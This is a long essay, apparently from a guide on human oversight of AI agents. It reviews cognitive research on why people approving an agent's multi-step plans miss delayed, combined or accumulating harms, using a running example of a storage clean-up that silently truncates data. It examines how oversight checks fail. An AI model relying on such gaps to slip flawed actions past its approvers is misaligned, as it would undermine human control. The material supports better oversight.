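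Looking ahead is only part of what makes a strong chess player. Kahneman and Klein write in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that grandmasters differed from weaker players mainly in how quickly they could tell whether a line of play was promising. Other researchers estimated that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and so doesn't need to calculate every possibility. Someone who has reviewed hundreds of database migrations may likewise know at once which step to worry about, and can devote their limited memory to that step.

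Even experts' mental simulations are short. In *Sources of Power*, Klein says the ones he studied were not very elaborate, which he attributes to limited working memory. In a passage that a reader copied onto Bookmate, a reading platform, he says a simulation has to do its job in six steps with "a maximum of three moving parts". Much of Klein's evidence comes from interviews and field observation, so these figures roughly describe what experts do and are not a measured limit.

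The storage plan slightly exceeds both figures. At least four things change or matter: the originals, the copies, the backups and the report. The loss takes about seven steps, from the tool shortening the text to staff finding the cut sentences, and several come after the end of the plan on the screen.

Klein says experts get around the limit by writing things down, drawing diagrams, or treating several steps as one. A database engineer might think of copying, comparing and deleting as a single step called "moving the tables". This leaves room to think about the backups and the report, but the engineer no longer examines the copying, which is where the fault occurs. Whether that is safe depends on how reliable such moves have been in the engineer's experience, and on whether this copying tool is like the ones they have used before.

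A more basic difference between Klein's experts and someone approving an agent's plan is that the commanders thought of the option themselves, and it came to mind because they had seen similar fires. Klein (1993) warns that when an option comes from another person or a decision support system, the decision maker is likely to lack background knowledge of its strengths and weaknesses, which makes it risky to go ahead. He suggests that such systems may need to supply that background along with the recommendation. Someone approving an agent's plan is in this position, even if they could have written a good plan themselves.

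Missing knowledge was also the main cause of the mistakes that Klein reviewed. Firefighters, airline pilots and intensive care nurses described about 450 decisions and admitted that 25 were wrong. Klein attributed 21 of those to lack of experience. The count includes only errors that people recognised and admitted, so the true number may be higher and the mix of causes may differ.

One of his cases shows how forgetting a single causal link can mislead someone who is otherwise reasoning well. During a simulated flight, the oil pressure in one engine fell almost to the point where the crew would have to shut it down. The flight engineer reduced power instead, which reduced the flow of fuel. Flowing fuel helps to cool an engine, so the temperature rose. The engineer had learned this in training but had forgotten it, so he took the heat as a sign that the oil system was about to fail and turned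 the engine off.

In *Sources of Power*, Klein describes a related mistake he calls the garden path fallacy. A person takes one step after another, and each makes so much sense that they don't notice how far they have strayed from the main road. An approver who reads a plan and agrees to each step in turn could make the same mistake.

### What small errors add up to

Suppose an approver predicts each step of a plan correctly 95% of the time. If every step is equally hard, and a mistake on one makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely, the chance of getting all of them right is

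P = pⁿ

where p is the accuracy on each step and n is the number of steps. For ten steps this is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For six it is about 74%, and for twenty about 36%. To get all ten right 95% of the time, the approver would need to be right about 99.5% of the time on each.

The formula is useful mainly as a warning that good judgement about single steps doesn't guarantee good judgement about a plan. Real mistakes can be more or less frequent than it predicts.

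An approver's mistakes often come in groups. Someone who misunderstands the copying tool may misjudge the comparison, the deletion and the backup for the same reason. Grouping makes a perfect run more likely than if the mistakes were independent, because it concentrates them in fewer attempts. Suppose an approver judges each step of a ten-step plan correctly 95% of the time. They would judge the whole plan correctly 95% of the time if they always got either every step right or every step wrong, but only 50% of the time if they never made more than one mistake per plan. Anything in between is possible, so knowing how well someone judges single steps is not enough to predict how well they judge plans.

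Some mistakes also cancel out. A pulley can turn in only two directions, so a person who mistakenly reverses the direction twice still gets the right answer. With a 5% chance of a reversal at each of ten steps, the final direction is right about 67% of the time, compared with 60% for getting every step right. Some mistakes in judging a plan are also harmless, such as misjudging how long the copying will take when nothing depends on the time. A mistake about the shortened text is different, because a second mistake won't restore the missing text.

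Errors can also become more likely as the chain goes on, in which case the formula underestimates how often long chains go wrong. Hegarty and Sims's students with low spatial ability were wrong 2% of the time about parts at the start of the first pulley system. At that rate, even a chain of ten inferences would contain an error only about 18% of the time, but the students were wrong 42% of the time about parts at the end. Someone who tests approvers on short plans and uses the formula to predict how they will do on long ones could therefore greatly overestimate their accuracy.

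The relevant length of a plan is the number of steps an approver has to imagine before they next learn what actually happened. If they pause the plan after step 2 and compare a few long entries in the copies with the originals, they no longer have to rely on a guess about the copies when they imagine the deletion, the backups and the report.

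## Keeping track of several changes at once

A plan can set off several separate chains of effects. In the storage example, the old backups expire on one schedule and staff prepare their quarterly report on another, and the harm depends on which date comes first. An approver could follow either schedule to its end and find nothing wrong, because the problem shows only when the two are compared.

### One imagined object at a time

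Balaban and Ullman (2025), in *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination*, tested how many moving objects people can imagine at once. They ran nine experiments with 313 people in total, and publicly registered each one before collecting data. Participants watched an animation and then continued the motion in their minds. In the basic set-up, according to Harvard University's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination*, a ball bounced as if on a racquetball court and then vanished, and people judged when it would have hit the ground. Other people saw two balls bounce at quite different rhythms before both vanished.

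People's estimates agreed with the true times when there was one ball, but their answers changed substantially when there were two. Balaban and Ullman compared the two-ball answers with two computer models. The parallel model moves both balls forward together, while the serial model moves one ball at a time. Suppose two hidden balls would land after two and three seconds. Someone simulating them in parallel would expect landings at about those times. Someone who simulated one ball's whole fall before starting the other could time the first landing correctly, but would expect the second at about five seconds. The serial model matched people's answers better.

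The two researchers had expected a limit of three or four objects, partly because people can follow about that many when they can see them. The review *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits* puts the usual limit for visible moving objects at around four, or fewer when the display is crowded or the objects move fast.

Follow-up experiments ruled out the possibility that people imagined both balls well and merely struggled to give two answers. People did much better when both balls stayed in view until they landed. The serial pattern remained when the balls disappeared behind something, as objects do in ordinary life, and when the researchers made the physics extremely simple. Offering people extra money for correct answers made little difference.

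People did slightly better when the two balls moved in tandem before vanishing, and very strong cues that the balls formed a group reduced the bottleneck but didn't remove it. Balaban and Ullman conclude that people can probably move only one object at a time in their imagination.

This is hard to reconcile with the intuitive physics engine, which moves all ten blocks of a falling tower together. Ullman says he can close his eyes and see a tower of blocks fall, and that it doesn't feel limited. Perhaps people treat the tower as one group, or imagine its blocks moving one at a time without noticing. The two-ball experiments don't settle this, but they show that a vivid impression of many things moving is weak evidence that a person has worked out where each will go.

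The limit matters less when the two processes don't affect each other while they run, as with the expiring backups and the quarterly report. An approver can work out one date, write it down, and then work out the other.

This matters more when one process can affect another before it finishes. Suppose that one of the unread tables is a log that nobody has looked at for 60 days, but a program still adds an entry every few minutes. If the program adds an entry after the agent has compared the row counts but before the agent deletes the original, that entry is lost. An approver who imagines the agent's steps and the program's steps separately might think both work, and would notice the problem only by putting them on the same timeline. A plan that stops the program before the copying starts would be safer, and the approver wouldn't have to picture both processes at once.

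### Facts that matter only in combination

Some problems are hard even though nothing in them moves. Suppose a bar graph shows how well people sleep after drinking coffee. If only evening coffee disturbs sleep, the effect of coffee depends on the time of day, which statisticians call a two-way interaction. If evening coffee disturbs only people who rarely drink coffee, the interaction is three-way. Each further condition gives the reader another variable to take into account.

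Halford and colleagues used interactions like these in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) to test how many variables people can relate to each other. The participants were 30 academics (University of Queensland, *How much information is too much information?*, 2005), who had to complete partial descriptions of interactions shown in bar graphs. They were markedly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. Halford and colleagues conclude that people can process about four related variables at most.

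Interactions suit this purpose because people can't easily solve them in pieces. Someone who asks only whether coffee disturbs sleep will average over mornings and evenings, and over regular and occasional drinkers. They may conclude that it disturbs sleep a little, which could be wrong for every group in the graph. They have to consider all three variables together, because the effect of coffee depends on the time of day, and the effect of the time of day depends on the person's habits. If each variable has two values, three variables produce eight cases to compare, four produce 16 and five produce 32. A pulley system is easier to break up because people can usually work out how one part moves from the motion of the part before it.

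To refuse step 4 of the storage plan, the deletion, an approver has to combine four facts:

1. The copying tool shortens long text.
2. Counting rows doesn't reveal the loss.
3. Staff will need the full text after the deletion.
4. The last full backup expires before they look for it.

Each of the four facts could be true or false, which gives 16 combinations, and only one of them causes staff to permanently lose text they need. An approver who considers each fact separately, assuming the rest of the plan is sound, will find no reason to refuse.

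The storage plan allows a shortcut that Halford and colleagues designed their problems to exclude. The approver can judge the plan by tracking only where the full text exists after each step. They could also merge the first two facts into "nobody has verified these copies". So people may still be able to judge a plan whose outcome depends on five facts, even though the study found a limit of four variables, with 30 people and one kind of graph. But the limit suggests that approvers need a good question to organise the facts, because they are unlikely to notice the problem just by holding all the facts in mind.

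The academics' task was easier in one respect, because they had all the relevant variables in the graphs and instructions to relate them. The approver of the storage plan has to find the four facts first, and then realise that they need to be considered together.

### Lost blocks, reversed events and impossible odds

If people imagine physical events by running something like a video game's physics engine, they should rarely make certain mistakes. *Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2019) identifies three and tests for each with an experiment. A physics engine doesn't lose objects, because a missing table leg would change everything that happens next. It also keeps events in order, because it moves everything forward on a shared clock. And if people judge how likely something is by counting how often it happens across several runs,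 their answers should obey the basic rules of probability.

In the first experiment, 100 people saw a picture of an unstable tower of ten coloured blocks and chose which of four pictured collapsed towers it could have produced. The other three were impossible because, depending on the question, they had one to three blocks too few, an extra block, or a block of the wrong colour or shape. The standing tower stayed on the screen throughout, so people could have counted its blocks.

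Participants chose the correct picture on 45% of the questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They were right 69% of the time when each wrong picture was missing three blocks, and 59% when it was missing one. They were right only 19% of the time when the wrong pictures had a block of the wrong shape. Someone running a full simulation would need to keep track of shape, because it affects how blocks fall. Only three people made no mistakes.

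**Order.** Another 60 people watched the first two seconds of scenes lasting about ten seconds, then had to say whether a red object or a blue object would hit the ground first. A separate chain of events led to each object's landing. In one type of scene, two balls rolled down separate sets of ramps. On average, people answered 4.77 of 12 questions correctly, or 40%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. They did this badly even though the objects always landed at least two-thirds of a second apart.

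The researchers designed these scenes to mislead. When the clip stopped, the object that would land second was moving faster, had travelled further or had fewer obstacles ahead. Most everyday scenes are probably easier, so the 40% doesn't show how well people usually judge order. The researchers argue that a simulation with a shared clock should get the order right even in these scenes.

The serial limit that Balaban and Ullman found later weakens this argument, because people who simulate one ball at a time have no shared timeline from which to tell the order. But a clumsy serial simulation would probably produce errors in both directions and bring accuracy down towards 50%. People scored below 50%, which suggests that many were following a cue that the designers had made misleading, such as "the faster ball wins". Of the 60 participants, 35 said they had used rules, eight some form of simulation,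 and eight both.

An approver could make a similar mistake about the storage plan. The 30 days before the backups expire may seem like a long time, and a report that already exists may seem closer than a deadline buried in the backup settings, but the approver can't tell from either impression which comes first.

In the third experiment, 60 participants watched clips of a pink ball falling towards grass with a hole in it while a cannonball flew towards the ball. Each clip stopped before the two could meet. Participants rated how likely the ball was to end up on the grass. Separately, they rated how likely it was that the cannonball would hit the ball and the ball would then end up on the grass. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because every time it happens, the ball ends up on the grass. Yet on average people rated it about seven percentage points higher, and 62% of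 them made this mistake on more than half of the pairs of ratings.

Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy, and had seen it mainly in questions about people. In the best-known example, participants judged that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Someone who estimated the cannonball odds by counting simulated outcomes shouldn't make this mistake, because if the cannonball knocks the ball onto the grass in four imagined runs out of ten, the ball must reach the grass in at least those four.

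### Leaving part of the scene still

Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, replied that a simulation can produce this error if it doesn't move every object. People have to imagine the cannonball flying when the question mentions it. If the question asks only about the pink ball, they sometimes leave the cannonball where it is, even though it is on the screen and heading for the ball, so their two answers come from different imagined scenes.

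In their model, the judged chances are

P(grass) = s × [h × g + (1 − h) × d] + (1 − s) × d

P(hit and grass) = h × g

Here s is the chance that the person simulates the cannonball when the question doesn't mention it, and h is the chance that the cannonball hits the ball. The chance that the ball lands on the grass is g after a hit and d without one.

For example, if the ball is above the hole, with h = 0.8, g = 0.9 and d = 0.05, the chance of a hit followed by a landing on the grass is 72%. Someone who always simulates the cannonball puts the total chance of grass at 73%, which is consistent with that 72%. Someone who leaves the cannonball still says 5%, because the ball seems to be falling into the hole. If people simulate the cannonball 87% of the time, their average answer is 64%, so the group rates a hit followed by grass as more likely than grass alone.

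The model also predicts when the error should disappear. If d is 0.95 and the ball starts above the grass, the ball will probably land on the grass whether or not anyone imagines the cannonball. The average answer for grass is then about 92%, well above 72%.

Bass and colleagues tested this on 60 people with 15 scenes, varying where the ball started and how directly the cannonball was aimed. People rated h, g and d separately, so the researchers had to fit only s, and the best value was 0.87. Across the scenes, the model's predicted gaps between the two answers correlated at 0.91 with the real gaps. Averaged over all 15 scenes, people didn't commit the fallacy, but in the four scenes most like those in the original experiment, they rated the joint event nine points higher than grass alone.

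This is a strong reply because one simple assumption explains both the error and its absence. It is also supported by the original experiment, where people who said they had simulated the scenes made larger conjunction errors than the others. That would be surprising if the errors came from using rules instead of simulation. But people also made the error in some scenes where the model predicted little or none. And the 87% could mean either that most people always imagined the cannonball and a few never did, or that everyone sometimes forgot it.

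Bass and colleagues tested only cannonball scenes, so their result doesn't explain why people miss absent blocks or reverse the order of events. They also don't explain how people decide what is relevant enough to move. Other forms of partial simulation might explain older findings. For example, people often expect an object dropped from an aeroplane to fall straight down, perhaps because they simulate its fall but not its forward motion.

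If approvers simulate plans in the same partial way, their answers will depend on the question's wording. They have no reason to simulate the copying tool when asked "Will deleting these tables cause a serious loss?", but they do when asked "Could the copying tool damage the text, so that deleting the originals destroys the only good version?" An approver might answer 2% to the general question and 5% to the detailed one. Those numbers contradict each other, because the general question already covers the loss described in the detailed one.

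Asking both questions is therefore a quick way to check whether an approver has left something out. On Bass and colleagues' account, the 2% is the more suspect figure. But they don't claim that their model explains every conjunction fallacy, and in the Linda example the detailed description may sound more convincing than it should. A contradiction gives the approver a reason to look at how the copying tool works, which is better than just raising the lower number.

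### Changing from simulation to a rule

People may also stop simulating when it takes too long. In *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed students drawings of marbles in cups and asked how far each cup would have to tilt before a marble fell out. The drawings covered 54 combinations of cup shape, how full the cup was, marble shape and marble size. They analysed the answers of 42 students.

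The students guessed almost eight degrees too high on average when a cup needed to tilt less than about 65 degrees, and almost ten degrees too low when it needed to tilt further. A model that simulates the marbles with some random error matched the answers well for the smaller angles but couldn't reproduce the low guesses for the larger ones. Those were better matched by a simple rule that ignores how the marbles move and adds up weighted scores for the shape of the cup, how full it is, and the shape and size of the marbles.

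Li and colleagues combined the two:

- **If T ≤ θ**, the answer is the average result of the simulated runs.
- **If T > θ**, the answer is the weighted sum of the four features plus a constant.

T is how long the simulation would take, and θ is the point at which people give up on it. In the model, people imagine the cup turning at a steady speed, so a larger angle means a longer simulation. The best value for θ was 68.2 degrees. The combined model's correlation with the students' answers was 0.83, compared with 0.77 for simulation alone and 0.73 for the rule alone. Its typical error was about 10 degrees, compared with 17 for simulation and 12 for the rule.

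The evidence for a switch is indirect. Li and colleagues didn't measure how long anyone simulated, and they fitted the model to the same answers they used to judge it. The angle was also both the quantity people were estimating and the measure of how much effort it took to simulate. People who are unsure of an amount often guess towards the middle of the range, which would also lead them to overestimate small angles and underestimate large ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a person may use several strategies on one cup, and that something other than effort may sometimes lead people to use the rule.

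In *Resource bounds on mental simulations*, Wang and Ullman report a similar change but explain it without a rule. They asked people to judge when a stream of water would fill a container. After a certain time, which they call the switch point, the pattern of answers changed. The switch point came later for people who could remember longer strings of digits, at about 5 seconds on average for those who managed five digits and about 10 seconds for those who managed eight. These estimates are rough, and only five people were in the five-digit group. Wang and Ullman suggest that people imagine water as a limited supply of particles, and that when the supply runs out, they keep simulating more coarsely by reusing the particles and treating each one as larger.

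Either explanation would be a concern for someone approving a long plan, because they may use a cruder method for their last predictions than for their first. They might think carefully about what the copying tool does to a table, but rely on something like "backups make things safe" by the time they reach the backup step. These experiments don't show that people judging software switch in this way, or after how many steps.

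Using a rule instead of simulating sometimes works well. Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021), in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*, describe an experiment in which people watched a ball bounce around a table and predicted which of two targets it would reach first. When the layout guaranteed that the ball would reach one target first whatever path it took, people answered much sooner than a simulation model predicted, apparently because they saw that they didn't need to work out the bounces.

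In another experiment that Davis and colleagues describe, a rule did much worse. People had to say whether a narrow glass or a wide one, of the same height and filled to the same level, would have to tilt further before water poured out. The answer is the narrow one. Of 20 people who answered without picturing the glasses, 19 were wrong, while those who imagined tilting them were much more successful. An approver with a rule is better off knowing which kinds of plan it was made for. For example, "the agent copies the data before deleting it" suits only plans in which somebody checks what the copies contain.

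### Whether people simulate, and how much

Researchers disagree about whether people simulate at all when they answer a particular question. In *Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics* (2021), Ludwin-Peery and colleagues present the three experiments as a challenge to the core predictions of simulation theory. They argue that the reversed order of events is evidence that people weren't using probabilistic simulation for those judgements. Bass and colleagues accept the conjunction errors but dispute this inference, since a person who simulates only part of a scene is still simulating.

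Researchers also disagree about how much simulation people do. Davis and colleagues, who include Ludwin-Peery, agree that something like simulation sometimes plays a role, but conclude that it makes up "at most a small part" of physical reasoning. Among those who give it a larger role, the open questions are how many objects a person can imagine moving at once, which ones they leave still, and how long they keep simulating. Balaban and Ullman's serial limit, Bass and colleagues' partial simulation and the two accounts of a switch are proposed answers to these questions.

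The first disagreement has to be settled task by task, as one experiment shows. Davis and colleagues describe how people predicted where a swinging pendulum's weight would go if someone cut the string. People did very badly when they drew the weight's path, often getting even the general shape wrong, but they were much more accurate when they placed a bucket to catch it. The physical situation was the same, so people seem to have used different methods depending on what they had to produce.

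The remedy that is likely to work depends on why the approver made the mistake. If they left the copying tool out of their simulation, a question that mentions the tool may be enough to make them include it. If they approved the deletion because of a rule such as "copied data is safe", the same question may only lead them to repeat the rule, and showing them a shortened entry from one of the copies would be more useful.

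## Foreseeing delays, accumulation and feedback

An approver can have all the relevant facts and still misjudge a plan whose effects arrive late, add up over time or change whatever caused them. In the pulley experiments, many mistakes seemed to happen because people lost their place in a chain of steps they could otherwise follow. When quantities accumulate, many people start from a wrong rule, and giving them more time does little to correct it.

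### Stocks, flows, delays and feedback

A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, such as the water in a bathtub. A flow is the rate at which something enters or leaves the stock. The two are related by simple arithmetic:

stock at the end = stock at the start + total inflow − total outflow

A stock rises whenever its inflow is larger than its outflow, even if the inflow is shrinking. A government's debt is a stock and its yearly deficit is a flow into it, so the debt keeps growing as the deficit falls, until the deficit reaches zero.

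A delay is the time between an action and its effect, or between the effect and the moment someone notices it. Feedback occurs when an effect changes its own cause. A thermostat uses feedback to keep a room's temperature steady, turning the heating off when the room gets warm. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker produces runaway feedback, because each sound from the speaker goes back into the microphone and comes out louder.

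### The department store

In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) tested whether people can work out how a stock changes from a graph of its flows. They gave 173 graduate students, mostly from MIT, a graph with two jagged lines showing how many people entered and left a department store each minute for 30 minutes. All the students had studied calculus, though the questions didn't require it.

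| Question | Right answer | Students who got it right |
|---|---|---|
| When did the most people enter? | Minute 4 | 96% |
| When did the most people leave? | Minute 21 | 95% |
| When were the most people in the store? | Minute 13 | 44% |
| When were the fewest people in the store? | Minute 30 | 31% |

The third question can be answered by noticing that the "entering" line is above the "leaving" line until minute 13 and below it afterwards, so the store fills until then and empties from then on. The answer to the fourth must be either the start or the end. The area between the lines is twice as large after minute 13 as before it, so the store loses more people than it had gained and is emptiest at the end. When Cronin and colleagues asked 12 office staff which area was larger, all of them answered correctly.

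The most common wrong answer to the third question was minute 8, when arrivals exceeded departures by the most. For the fourth it was minute 17, when departures exceeded arrivals by the most. About three students in ten gave each of these answers. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a total has the same shape as the flow that feeds it. In a later experiment, 282 students drew the number of people in the store over time. Only 54% drew the right pattern, and 71% of the wrong drawings copied the shape of the inflow or of the difference between the flows.

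### Why more time and clearer displays help little

If the task had overloaded the students' memory, an easier version should have helped them. Cronin and colleagues cut the data to 12 minutes and presented it to different students as a line graph, a bar graph, a table or sentences. Depending on the format, between 47% and 69% identified the minute when the most people were in the store. Students did best with bar graphs, but their advantage over those with line graphs could have been due to chance. So could any improvement from shortening the original line graph. Changing the store to a bathtub didn't help either, though only 13 people saw that version.

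To motivate 32 undergraduates, another experiment let them leave as soon as they had answered all four questions correctly. Otherwise they had to stay for an hour. On the first attempt, 16% found the fullest minute, compared with 19% of a group without the incentive. The experimenters then told the 32 students which answers were wrong and let them try again. Many didn't believe they were wrong. The share who had found the fullest minute rose to 28% on the second attempt and 81% by the sixth, then stopped rising. Some of that improvement may have come from ruling out wrong minutes, since the graph stayed the same.

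The clearest evidence that people use a wrong rule comes from a very simple task. Each minute, ten people enter a store that starts empty and five leave, and students write down how many are inside after each of the first five minutes. The answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. Of 37 undergraduates, 18 got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5 every time, giving the net flow as the total. Writing had helped some people with pulleys, but it doesn't help when people write down the wrong quantity.

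### How much depends on the wording

Hämäläinen, Luoma and Saarinen, in *On the importance of behavioral operational research*, argue that the department-store task misleads people. The first two questions train people to look for peaks in the lines, and a box marked "can't be determined" suggests that the later questions may have no answer. They removed those two questions and the box, smoothed the lines, and began by asking when the number of people in the store increased and when it decreased. Of the 32 students who saw this version, 88% correctly identified the minute with the most people in the store and 72% the minute with the fewest, compared with 41% and 24% of the 37 students who saw the original.

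A group of 63 who got the new questions with the old jagged lines did equally well, so smoothing the lines probably didn't cause the improvement. But the improvement nearly disappeared when Hämäläinen and colleagues split their opening question in two, asking separately about the increase and the decrease. Of the 113 people who got this version, 58% found the fullest minute, compared with 57% on the original task.

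Other research supports the idea that presentation matters. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task design* reports that about 80% of 277 participants, aged 18 to 75, solved stock-and-flow problems posed purely in words. But posing a problem in words isn't enough by itself, because fewer than half the students who read Cronin and colleagues' minute-by-minute sentences found the fullest minute.

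These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that most educated adults don't understand accumulation. Many seem to know that a store fills up when more people enter than leave, but they don't apply this unless a question leads them to it. For approvers, this should be easier to fix than a lack of understanding, because a company can put the right question beside a plan. But someone still has to recognise that the plan involves a stock, which the agent's list of steps may not mention.

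Training also helps. In Sterman's *Does Formal System Dynamics Training Improve People's Understanding of Accumulation?*, students who had taken half a semester of lessons on such systems used a stock's flows to draw how the stock would change. About 25% drew the wrong pattern, compared with 46% of the earlier students who did the drawing task. A minority still reasoned by correlation, and few people who approve agents' plans will have taken such a course.

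### Ordering again before the first order arrives

People in the department-store experiments only read a graph. In the beer distribution game, a management exercise developed at MIT, they act on a system with delays and then deal with the results. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each orders beer from the next player up the chain, except the factory, which brews it. Orders and deliveries take several weeks of game time. Each week, players pay $0.50 for every unsold case and $1 for every case they owe but can't supply. Customers buy four cases a week until week 5, then eight a week until the end.

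Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analysed 11 games in which 44 players, including students and senior executives, managed a beer supply chain. Teams' costs averaged $2,028. A computer that followed a simple ordering rule, with well-chosen settings and no more information than the players had, kept costs to $204. Stocks ran out along the chain, players ordered more and more, and then the beer arrived all at once. Customers never wanted more than eight cases a week, but the factories' orders peaked at an average of 32.

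Sterman found that a short formula described most players well:

order = expected demand + a × (target − stock − b × orders on the way)

Here a is the share of a shortage that the player tries to make up each week, and b is the share of undelivered orders that the player takes into account. The best value of b is 1, but the players' average was 0.34, and only five of the 44 took more than two-thirds of their undelivered orders into account.

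Suppose a player is 20 cases short, orders 65% of the remaining shortage each week, and receives nothing for three weeks. Leaving aside orders that replace normal sales, a player who counts everything already on its way orders 13 cases, then about 5, then about 2, close to the 20 needed. A player who counts none of it orders 13 each week, for a total of 39. A player who counts 34% of it (b = 0.34) orders 31 in total. Sterman compares the mistake to that of a hungry diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes because the first hasn't come yet.

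Afterwards, Sterman asked players to sketch what the customers had bought. Most drew a rise to between 12 and 40 cases a week, followed by a fall. They blamed the customers for swings they had produced themselves, and many said better forecasts of demand would have helped. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, later told every player how likely each level of customer demand was. The swings in orders persisted, so uncertainty about the customers can't be the whole explanation.

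In an earlier experiment by Sterman on investment decisions, players also failed to allow for actions whose effects hadn't arrived, even though each played alone with full information and no time limit. The players here had to decide quickly, which might have made them careless, but the earlier result suggests that people make this mistake without time pressure too.

### Growth that multiplies

Feedback can also make a quantity grow in proportion to its own size, and people tend to underestimate where that leads. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, asked students at Swiss universities about a country with 974 cases of a disease. Cases grow by 26% a day. How many people will have been infected in 30 days if nobody intervenes? The students answered without a calculator. The correct calculation is

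974 × 1.26³⁰ ≈ 1,000,000

The median answer was 15,000, and 90% of the students guessed too low. Someone who wrongly assumed that cases would keep rising by 253 a day, as they did on the first day, would get about 8,600 after 30 days. The median was much closer to that number than to the real figure.

Schonger and Sele described the same growth to other students as cases doubling every three days, and these students' median answer was 256,000. When students were asked how long it would take to reach a million cases, the median answer was the correct 30 days with either wording, and only 21% of those given the doubling time guessed too long. That question is easier to get nearly right, because an error of about half a million cases corresponds to an error of only three days. The arithmetic is also easier, because ten doublings take 30 days and multiply the number of cases by about a thousand.

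Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found that estimates were much more accurate when a chart's vertical axis was logarithmic, so that each equal step up multiplied the quantity by the same amount.

Someone approving a process that fills a disk could use the same trick. Asking when the disk will be full is probably safer than asking how large an agent's log file will be next month. If the file takes up a thousandth of the disk and doubles every three days, it will take up about half the disk on day 27 and fill it around day 30.

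### When programs keep trying

Applying these findings to agents is an inference, since the experiments involved shops, beer and diseases. A person could make all of these errors at once when judging an automatic retry, in which a program that gets no answer sends its request again. Suppose an agent proposes this change to a company's programs: "If a request fails, send it again a minute later, until it succeeds." This sounds like it would make the programs more reliable.

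The following numbers are invented. A service can complete 1,000 requests a minute and normally receives 900. A maintenance job temporarily cuts its capacity to 800. The service also spends some effort on each request that it fails to complete, a fifth of what a successful one takes. The number of failures each minute is then

failures = 1.25 × (900 + last minute's failures − capacity)

or zero if the result is negative. The factor of 1.25 comes from the effort wasted on failed requests. The table shows what happens if the maintenance lasts three minutes, and what happens if it lasts four.

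| Minute | Failures, three-minute slowdown | Failures, four-minute slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 125 |
| 3 | 477 | 477 |
| 4 | 471 | 721 |
| 5 | 463 | 776 |
| 10 | 388 | 1,342 |
| 15 | 159 | 3,069 |

The service slowly recovers after three minutes of maintenance but never recovers after four, even though its full capacity has returned. Once failures exceed 500 a minute, retries waste so much capacity that they cause more failures than the service can clear. In the four-minute case, it completes only about 390 requests a minute by minute 15. Without retries, 500 requests would have failed during those four minutes and none afterwards.

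An approver who uses the correlation heuristic would expect the failures to stop when the maintenance stops, because the heuristic assumes that a total follows its cause. The programs sending the requests also resemble the players in the beer game. Each program repeats its request because no answer has come, and it has no information about how many repeats the others have sent. Sterman suspected a similar problem in real markets, where managers remember their own company's orders but don't know what competitors have ordered.

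Rather than calculate the table in their head, the approver could borrow the wording that worked for Hämäläinen and colleagues and ask when the number of waiting requests, counting repeats, will increase and when it will decrease. If nobody can answer, the approver has reason to have software calculate the number, or to require that programs wait longer after each failure and eventually stop retrying.

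### Thirty backups, fewer of them good

The storage plan contains a stock that changes without its total changing. On the day of the deletion, the company has 30 nightly backups with the full text. Each night it adds one with shortened text and discards the oldest. After t days, up to day 30, it has

full backups = 30 − t

shortened backups = t

The total number of backups is always 30, so anyone who checks each morning that the backups are running sees no change. Meanwhile, the number of useful backups falls to 20 on day 10, 10 on day 20 and zero on day 30, so none are left when the quarterly report fails on day 35. An approver who asks only whether backups exist would miss this decline.

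The delay does more damage if the agent repeats the plan. Suppose it proposes a similar clean-up of other tables every week, using the same copying tool. The approver will allow four more deletions, on days 7, 14, 21 and 28, before the first report fails. The earlier clean-ups look successful, but none has had time to fail. Like the beer players' undelivered orders, these deletions are actions whose consequences have not yet arrived. By day 35, staff have two days left to recover the text deleted on day 7.

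As a precaution, the approver can keep a list of approved deletions whose effects could still appear, and note for each the date by which every regular user of the data will have needed it. For tables that staff use quarterly, that date is about three months after the deletion. Until then, the approver shouldn't count the deletion as evidence that the next one is safe.

The delay also makes it harder to learn from the failure. Sterman's players tended to blame outside events that happened around the time of the trouble. When the report fails, staff may likewise first suspect whatever changed that week, perhaps an update to the reporting software, and spend some of their two remaining days on the wrong cause.

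## Knowing how far to trust one's own prediction

These mistakes would do less harm if people could tell when they were making them. An approver who doubted the copying tool in the storage plan could have someone open a copy before the agent deleted anything. A company could then let approvers rely on their forecasts most of the time and look more closely when they felt unsure. That policy works only if approvers are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right.

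### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested whether people know how well they understand everyday devices. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers.
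3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, showing how each step leads to the next.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

The ratings went down, and Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the illusion again for devices in three studies with 607 people in total.

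The exception for procedures matters here because an agent's plan looks like a procedure. An approver may correctly believe they know the order of the six steps in the storage plan, but mistake this for knowing what the copying tool does to a long text field.

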